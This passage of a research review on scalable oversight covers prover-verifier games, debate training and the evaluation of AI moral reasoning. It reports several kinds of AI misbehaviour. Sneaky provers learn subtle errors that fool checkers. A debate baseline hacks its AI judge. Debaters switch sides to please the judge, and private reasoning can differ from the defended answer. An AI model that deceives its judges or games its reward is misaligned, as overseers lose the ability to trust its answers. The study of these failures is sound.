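Another approach is to reward solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if its reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate but began to solve each problem several times in one response, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

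The researchers then trained two models in alternation. The verifier learned from known answers to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The prover, which was about a thousand times larger, wrote the solutions. In its helpful role, it had to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in its sneaky role, with wrong ones. The researchers then used each round's sneaky solutions in training the next verifier.

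If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch, the reward in the helpful role was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The prover therefore loses 2 points for a wrong solution that scores 2 above average, so it is penalised most for the most persuasive errors, which ordinary RLHF would reward most. But it also loses a point for a right solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average.

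Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and better at judging its solutions, even though the only verifier in training was a small model. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. The $-1$ in the formula may be one cause, since it discourages methods that work but are hard for the verifier to follow.

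The method needs known answers and a verifier of suitable size. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The sneaky prover also learned to write subtler errors. In a pilot study, which the researchers admit had design flaws, people became worse at spotting these errors.

Checkability would help a judge reject answer B, because a false claim about who knew of the treatment is easier to refute when it is plain and comes with a reference to the relevant part of the report. But Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets someone check the answer even if the model reached it another way.

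Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, take this separation further. They train one model to find correct answers and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers. This removes the need to give up accuracy for clarity, but the reader now sees reasons written by a model that didn't find the answer. If the first model answered no to a doubtful user because of her tone, a good translator might still produce a clear argument about the 20 missing deaths.

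### What the results suggest about operative reasons

None of these experiments edited the relevant facts in a question to see whether training had made the model's answers depend on them. Accuracy is still some evidence that they do, and it is stronger evidence in maths than in the drug trial. D's model can get half its yes-or-no verdicts right by following the user's tone. The answer to a competition problem may be a number such as 704, which a model is very unlikely to reach by following tone or guessing. A model that solves three-quarters of a set of new problems must be giving answers that depend on the quantities in them. The debate-trained model and the baseline model at its peak therefore both probably responded to many good mathematical reasons.

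The baseline's later decline suggests that something else then gained influence. Learning to impress the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning maths did. The gap between the model's rewards on training problems and on held-out ones was large with the answer checker but much smaller with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model can learn especially easily to respond to approval, which is the wrong kind of reason, because the same trick can work on every question.

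The closest they came to testing operative reasons was telling Alice to deceive the judge with a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that she mentioned the instruction in her solution. After training, she ignored it and solved the problems about as accurately as a model that hadn't been given the instruction. So the instruction stopped determining her answers, and considerations about the problem took its place. This happened in both the baseline and debate, though the baseline model later hacked the judge. Because the instruction was present throughout training, the result doesn't show how the model would respond to an instruction it had never seen, or to a user's doubtful tone.

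There is even less evidence about whether the solutions show how the model reached its answers. In the debate experiment, the model reasoned in a private section that neither Bob nor the judge could read, then wrote the solution they saw. The reward depended on that visible solution, apart from a penalty if the private section had the wrong format. Training could therefore produce a model that finds an answer in one way and defends it in another. Comparing the two texts would be a useful start, although the private reasoning could also fail to show how the model reached its answer.

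Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Theirs did little better than guessing on programs written after RLHF. This may be because RLHF made the errors more convincing without creating any internal sign that they were errors, which would leave a probe nothing to detect.

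### When debate training should produce an honest model

Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch a safety case in which debate training helps to make a model honest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Elasky and colleagues summarise this one as depending on a reward signal that developers can trust, and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

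A reward signal is trustworthy if it rewards honesty even when the debaters are trying hard to win. The steady MCC in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence of such a signal so far, but it comes from maths problems and required a word limit. Carro and colleagues' mixed results with AI judges suggest that developers can't assume the same would hold for another judge or subject.

To converge, training has to get close to the Nash equilibrium that the theory describes. When Kenton and colleagues set Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other, Bob showed no clear improvement after about 25 per cent of training, and Alice showed none after about 40 per cent. The researchers saw no obvious cycles, in which each side keeps adopting tactics that the other has just abandoned. But players that stop improving may not have reached an optimum. In a separate experiment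 with known answers, Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the frozen judge of the truth, so debate hadn't fully drawn out his ability.

Exploration matters because training can reinforce only what a model produces. The models that began with instructions to deceive must have produced honest solutions often enough for training to favour them. A model that had learned to avoid certain honest answers might never produce them, so training could not reinforce them even if they would win. Kenton and colleagues call the instructions to deceive a relatively mild test, and leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

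Finally, an honest debater must be able to beat a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Competition problems hardly test this, because their solutions are short and a capable critic can often find the faulty step. Prover-estimator debate addresses this in theory for arguments that don't depend on every step being right, but Kenton and colleagues trained their models with ordinary critiques.

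If all these conditions held, the model should be honest, but an honest model can still fail to respond to good reasons. For example, D's model could sincerely report its verdict on the drug trial even though the user's tone had produced that verdict.

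## Questions without an answer key

Nearly all the experiments so far scored judges and models against known answers. But suppose a later, sound trial shows the heart drug would prevent 20 deaths a year in one region, mostly among people over 80. For the same money, the health service could open a clinic that would prevent 12 deaths a year, mostly among people in their thirties. A minister asks a model which to fund. Statistics can't settle the choice, because informed people disagree about how much age should count.

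Accuracy, the MCC and the ASD cannot be used here, because each needs someone to say which answer is true. Researchers can still estimate $i$, for example by varying the minister's tone. Otherwise, they can only assess the quality of the reasons, which requires some idea of what makes a reason good.

### Two criteria

On a substantive criterion, a good answer depends on the actual reasons, each in proportion to its importance. If age matters to a certain degree, the recommendation should depend on age to that degree. On a procedural criterion, a good answer is one that survives fair objection and reflection. Irving and Askell give an example of a procedural criterion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). An aligned answer could be defined as the one a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding her biases. They call this her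 answer in reflective equilibrium.

The substantive criterion requires a judge who can recognise which considerations matter. If she doesn't see that young people's interests matter, her verdicts are wrong, and she may never find out. The procedural criterion requires a judge who considers objections, notices when a reply fails and revises her view. She doesn't have to know the answer beforehand, but somebody has to decide what counts as a fair objection and when she has reflected long enough.

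Realists about value hold that some considerations count in favour of an action whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, surviving objections is evidence that a recommendation rests on good reasons, but a whole society could reflect carefully and still be wrong. Anti-realists deny this independence. Many think that reasons depend on people's attitudes, perhaps those they would have after reflection. On that view, the procedure determines which reasons are good, and the substantive criterion adds nothing.

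Suppose five panels deliberate fairly, and three choose the clinic while two choose the drug. A realist will conclude that at least two panels made a mistake, unless the reasons are evenly balanced. An anti-realist may conclude that every panel found the right answer for its own members. Irving and Askell don't take sides, but they point out that nobody can yet train a model on what is objectively good, even if it exists.

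An answer can meet both criteria without responding to good reasons. For example, a model could copy a wise philosopher's recommendation without the number of deaths or the patients' ages influencing what it wrote.

### From true answers to the right thing to do

Some supporters of debate argue that a method for finding the truth would also solve the rest of alignment, because people could ask a model that always tells the truth what they ought to do. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls this a motte and bailey, the tactic of making an ambitious claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that oversight will lead to any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The ambitious claim is that the model will correctly tell a minister what to fund. Michael objects that nobody knows how to produce a training signal for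 the ambitious claim. He does not oppose debate itself, and his own experiments found that it helps human judges.

One problem is that people don't always ask for what they want. The minister might ask for the option that saves the most lives when she cares about years of life. If the older patients would live another 8 years on average and the younger ones another 45, the drug adds 160 years of life and the clinic 540. An overseer who saw only her request would reward an answer that recommended the drug.

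If developers let ministers judge the outputs themselves, debaters would need information about each minister's values to select relevant arguments, so no single debater would suit them all. Developers also need a model to stand in for the judge during most of the training. That model can apply one set of norms about evidence to factual questions, but on questions of value it has to stand in for many different people, and it may do so badly for people unlike those in its training data.

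Michael considers a second gap more serious, between what people think they want and what they would want on reflection. The minister's ideal self doesn't exist, so it can't provide labels.

What the judge would want on reflection doesn't provide a training signal, because nobody can observe it to check a model's prediction. This is true even if, as a defender of the original argument could reply, it is a fact that a truthful model could report. Debate works by narrowing a dispute until the judge can check what remains, but the dispute about funding might narrow to whether a year of life counts for less at 85 than at 35. The judge can say how that question strikes her, but she can't look up the answer.

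The other methods have the same problem. In recursive reward modelling, helpers can check the death rates, estimate costs and collect objections, but someone still has to weigh the results against each other. In direct labelling, the rater weighs everything in her head and records only a verdict. If raters have authority over the question, as Coyne suggests for political controversies, their verdict can be legitimate without resting on good reasons.

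Michael proposes an experiment he calls specification sandwiching. It begins with a person who has a naive idea of what she wants. An AI system helps her reflect, understand her preferences better and restate her instructions. The experiment succeeds if she later judges the new instructions better than the old ones. Michael admits that a system could manipulate her into thinking so. He wants researchers to find out when such judgments are mistaken and to design the process to avoid those conditions.

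### What human-like philosophy would require

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains why the danger of manipulation is hard to remove. A highly capable system may foresee that a minister will approve a proposal described one way and reject the same proposal described another way. It can't settle which description is manipulative by asking her, because her answer will also depend on how it words the question. Other cases may be too complicated for her to understand.

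Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He sees much of philosophy as working out how concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes a general principle, compares it with intuitive judgements about particular cases and revises one or the other when they conflict. AI systems will have to extend concepts such as honesty and manipulation in this way, because they will face decisions unlike any that people have faced.

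Such a system needs both the capability and the disposition to reason like this. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. A system might know how people would extend the concept of manipulation and still decide by some other standard.

Training AI systems to respond to good reasons may be harder in ethics than elsewhere. A forecaster's predictions eventually come true or fail, and engineers can test safety arguments on less dangerous systems first. Ethical views never get this kind of feedback. Researchers can observe that opinions have converged, but that doesn't show that the shared opinion is right. There may also be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral practices to a question such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want AI systems to extend those practices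 as humans would, and systems that reason well in general might not do so on their own. Carlsmith likens this training to acculturation rather than to teaching maths.

He doesn't conclude that developers must solve ethics first. People often get philosophical questions wrong, and most of these mistakes don't permanently ruin anything. The worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are also easy to classify as bad. For harder cases, he recommends training on good examples of people applying their concepts to real decisions, using scalable oversight to go beyond human judgement, and developing tools that reveal how a system reasons.

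These tools matter most for getting answers that respond to good reasons, because an essay on the clinic can be based on a hidden guess about what the minister prefers, just as answer D was based on hidden deference to the user's tone.

### The case for studying human judges first

If human reflection sets the standard, it matters how well people reflect. In 2019, AI systems couldn't yet hold a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who corrects her biases when someone points them out will do better with debaters than alone, but one who welcomes arguments for her biases will do worse, because the debaters will learn to supply them. Debate may therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though they say this is only an intuition.

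Experimenters can measure a judge's ability only on questions whose answers they know. Irving and Askell therefore want to start with such questions and progress to questions about values. This plan works only if people who judge factual debates well also judge moral debates well, and they list whether this is true among the questions for social scientists to investigate.

Informal trials of debate show how easily a judge can go wrong. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and so believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, judges could ask questions along the way, and all of them picked the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but in the first, a simple misunderstanding misled the layperson as much as a bias could have.

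Irving and Askell also show that researchers can make progress with part of an answer key. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under names typical of White or African American applicants, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. An experiment could test whether a few steps of debate reduce the name's effect. This amounts to measuring $i$ for judges, and the method works for moral questions as well as factual ones.

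AI systems can now debate, so there is less need for human debaters. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that debates helped people correct false beliefs but made some AI judges less accurate. AI judges may therefore be poor substitutes for people in experiments on values, which strengthens the case for studying human judges. But most of the evidence so far comes from AI judges.

### Debates about moral questions

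In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge.

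Before a debate, the researchers told a debater that the judge would probably disagree with its belief, then let the debater choose a side. The models frequently switched to the side that suited the judge described to them, but rarely switched when they were given no description. The real judge had instructions to be objective, so the debaters were adapting to a personality the judge didn't have. If a minister's known opinions have the same effect, a debater might never present the case she most needs to hear, and the other debater would have to present it.

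All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, as measured by Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses as in chess. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, they suspect that the judge's own beliefs influenced its verdicts. Models trained on similar text may share many moral views, and a judge that agreed with the debaters would favour their sincere arguments even if those arguments were no better.

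Another result fits this alternative explanation. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's beliefs, it rated the ones that didn't match as clearer and more relevant. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the judge's beliefs beforehand and looking at questions where the judge and debater disagreed.

The judge also tended to reach the same verdict on a question whoever was arguing:

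| Format | Verdicts per question | Agreement between verdicts | Agreement expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking at once | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

For the last column, we assume that agreement means the share of verdicts that went to the more popular side. We would expect high agreement from a judge that found the better reasons every time, but also from one that had made up its mind before the debate, and we can't tell the two apart without an answer key.

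The effect of speaking order is easier to interpret. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Speaking second doesn't make an argument better, and we can know that without knowing the right answer to a moral dilemma. So the experiment showed a clear defect in the judge by changing an irrelevant feature, but it couldn't establish whether the judge responded to relevant ones.

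### Grading the reasoning with a rubric

A more direct approach is to grade the reasons themselves. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and the final collection has 23,018 criteria. Each is weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). A perfect answer meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones.

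A rubric for the minister's question might give 3 points for comparing the numbers of deaths, 2 for considering whether age should count and 1 for noting that the estimates are uncertain, with a weight of −3 for advising her to hide the figures. If answers earn points for avoiding negative criteria as well as for meeting positive ones, the maximum is 9. The bare answer "Fund the clinic" scores 3, or 33 per cent, because it doesn't advise her to hide the figures. An answer that also makes all three good points scores 100 per cent, whichever option it recommends.

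Chiu and colleagues wanted the rubrics to be neutral between conclusions. To check, they had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The average scores for the two sides were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the experts' reasoning scored well below the maximum of 1, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasoned badly.

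An AI judge marked the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers. On average, the reasoning met 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9 per cent of those about logically weighing one consideration against another. The judge sometimes disagreed with experts, and its lowest macro-F1 against their marks was about 0.76 across the model and dilemma types the researchers checked. Longer reasoning also had more chances to meet the criteria. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one.

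Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the experts wrote lists while the models wrote essays. They had models write rubrics too and measured how much of the human rubric's content each model's rubric contained. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Content covered by its rubric | Content covered by its essay |
|---|---|---|
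| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' rubrics also included points that the experts' rubrics lacked. Even in 100 cases chosen because the human rubrics had many unique points, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points made only by models and 2,542 made only by people. They found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so much of the models' apparent weakness came from how the experts had worded their criteria.

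Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than the original scores suggested. Their evidence is strongest for the ability to identify considerations. A model with 3 billion parameters covered nearly as much of the human rubrics as the largest models, so either this ability is common or the test is easy to pass with a long list. The small models fell much further behind when writing essays. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate skill from listing them.

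If even small models can list most of the relevant considerations, a helper or an opposing debater can remind a judge of any she has forgotten. But a rubric doesn't measure whether the considerations influenced the recommendation. A model could pick the clinic because the minister seems to favour it, then discuss deaths, age and uncertainty well enough to earn full marks.

### Consistency across like cases

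Without an answer key, researchers can check whether a model treats like cases alike. For example, they could swap the names of two regions and see whether the model still recommends the clinic. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues' finding that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

Logic provides some cases that should be treated alike whatever anyone's values are. "If an action is obligatory, it is permitted" is equivalent to "if an action isn't permitted, it isn't obligatory". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to accept the second form but often rejected the first. Without examples to follow, GPT-4o solved 94 per cent of problems about obligation and permission when the content agreed with common sense but 72 per cent when it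 didn't, although the content didn't affect whether the inferences were valid.

But some apparent inconsistencies are reasonable. When told that a person must look after her health, GPT-4o rejected the inference that she "can choose to" do so. Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error, but "can choose to" suggests that she may also choose not to. Someone has to decide which cases are alike, just as someone has to decide which edits are relevant.

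Consistency can also depend on superficial wording. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three small models whether actions were acceptable, either under a social rule or in light of their outcomes. Simple classifiers using only word frequencies perfectly distinguished the two kinds of question on the benchmark, but did no better than chance on 32 newly written items. A model that relied on such cues could look consistent across hundreds of similar questions until someone phrased one differently. Adjusting the internal activations that distinguished the two kinds of question also shifted the models' verdicts, so the framing itself may be an operative reason. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed, not that they reason from norms.

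A model that always recommends further consultation would pass any test of consistency, because it would give the same advice whether the clinic prevented 12 deaths or 1,200. To detect this, researchers have to include cases that call for different answers and decide how the answers should differ. That is easy when the clinic prevents 1,200 deaths but hard when it prevents about 12, where people disagree.

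### Convergence from opposed starting points

Suppose one copy of a model first favours the drug and another the clinic, but both recommend the clinic after exchanging arguments. Their agreement seems to be evidence that the reasons for the clinic are better, because neither starting point alone can explain it.

But two debaters who wanted to please the same minister would also converge. The models in the 2025 experiment often abandoned their own beliefs to suit the judge, so two models with opposed beliefs could end up on the same side. Researchers could detect this by changing the minister's opinions in the description the debaters are given. If the answer they agree on changes with her opinions, her approval is one of the reasons they agree on it.

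Shared training is harder to rule out. Both copies might recommend the clinic again because the people who labelled their training data cared more about younger patients, and changing the minister wouldn't affect that. The researchers could test this by changing the facts so that the clinic prevented only one death. If both copies still recommended it with the same confidence, the arguments they exchanged probably had little to do with their agreement.

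Failure to converge is only weak evidence that answers don't respond to good reasons. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even in reflective equilibrium. *MoReBench* showed that experts can argue equally well for either side of many dilemmas, at least by the standard of its rubrics. Training a model to converge on such questions would teach it to hide a reasonable disagreement.

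### Expert objections that go unanswered

An overseer might also trust a recommendation if experts try to refute it and the model can answer every objection. An economist could object that the clinic's costs will rise, and a philosopher that favouring the young is unfair. If the model can't answer one of them, the overseer has a reason to lower its score. This test comes closest to the procedural criterion, and it doesn't require the experts to agree on what to fund.

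A skilled advocate could pass even if none of the objections affected its answer. It might choose the clinic because of the minister's tone and then write a plausible reply to whatever the experts said. If her tone had been different, it would have defended the drug just as well. GPT-5-chat's preference for insincere arguments suggests that we couldn't identify such a model by the quality of its replies.

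A better test would check whether objections change the recommendation when they should. Researchers could give the model a sound objection, such as evidence that the clinic would prevent only 2 deaths, and an unsound one that misreads 12 as 2. A model that answers for good reasons should reconsider after the first and correct the second. A model that acts as an advocate would defend the clinic against both, while one that gives in to pressure would abandon it both times. This test works where experts agree that an objection is sound, so it suits questions about the facts behind the decision better than the question of how much weight to give age.

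A model could pass all these tests and still overlook a good reason. Suppose everyone who labelled the training data gave too little weight to patients who can't speak for themselves. A model trained on these labels might discount such patients in every similar case, reach the same view from opposed starting points and answer every objection its examiners raised, because the examiners had the same blind spot. It might even change its recommendation correctly when the number of deaths changed. A realist would say the model had missed a reason that existed before anyone recognised it. An anti-realist could say the examiners hadn't finished reflecting, since they had never heard the case for those patients. On either view, an objection from someone who cares for such patients might help, whereas more test cases from the same examiners wouldn't.
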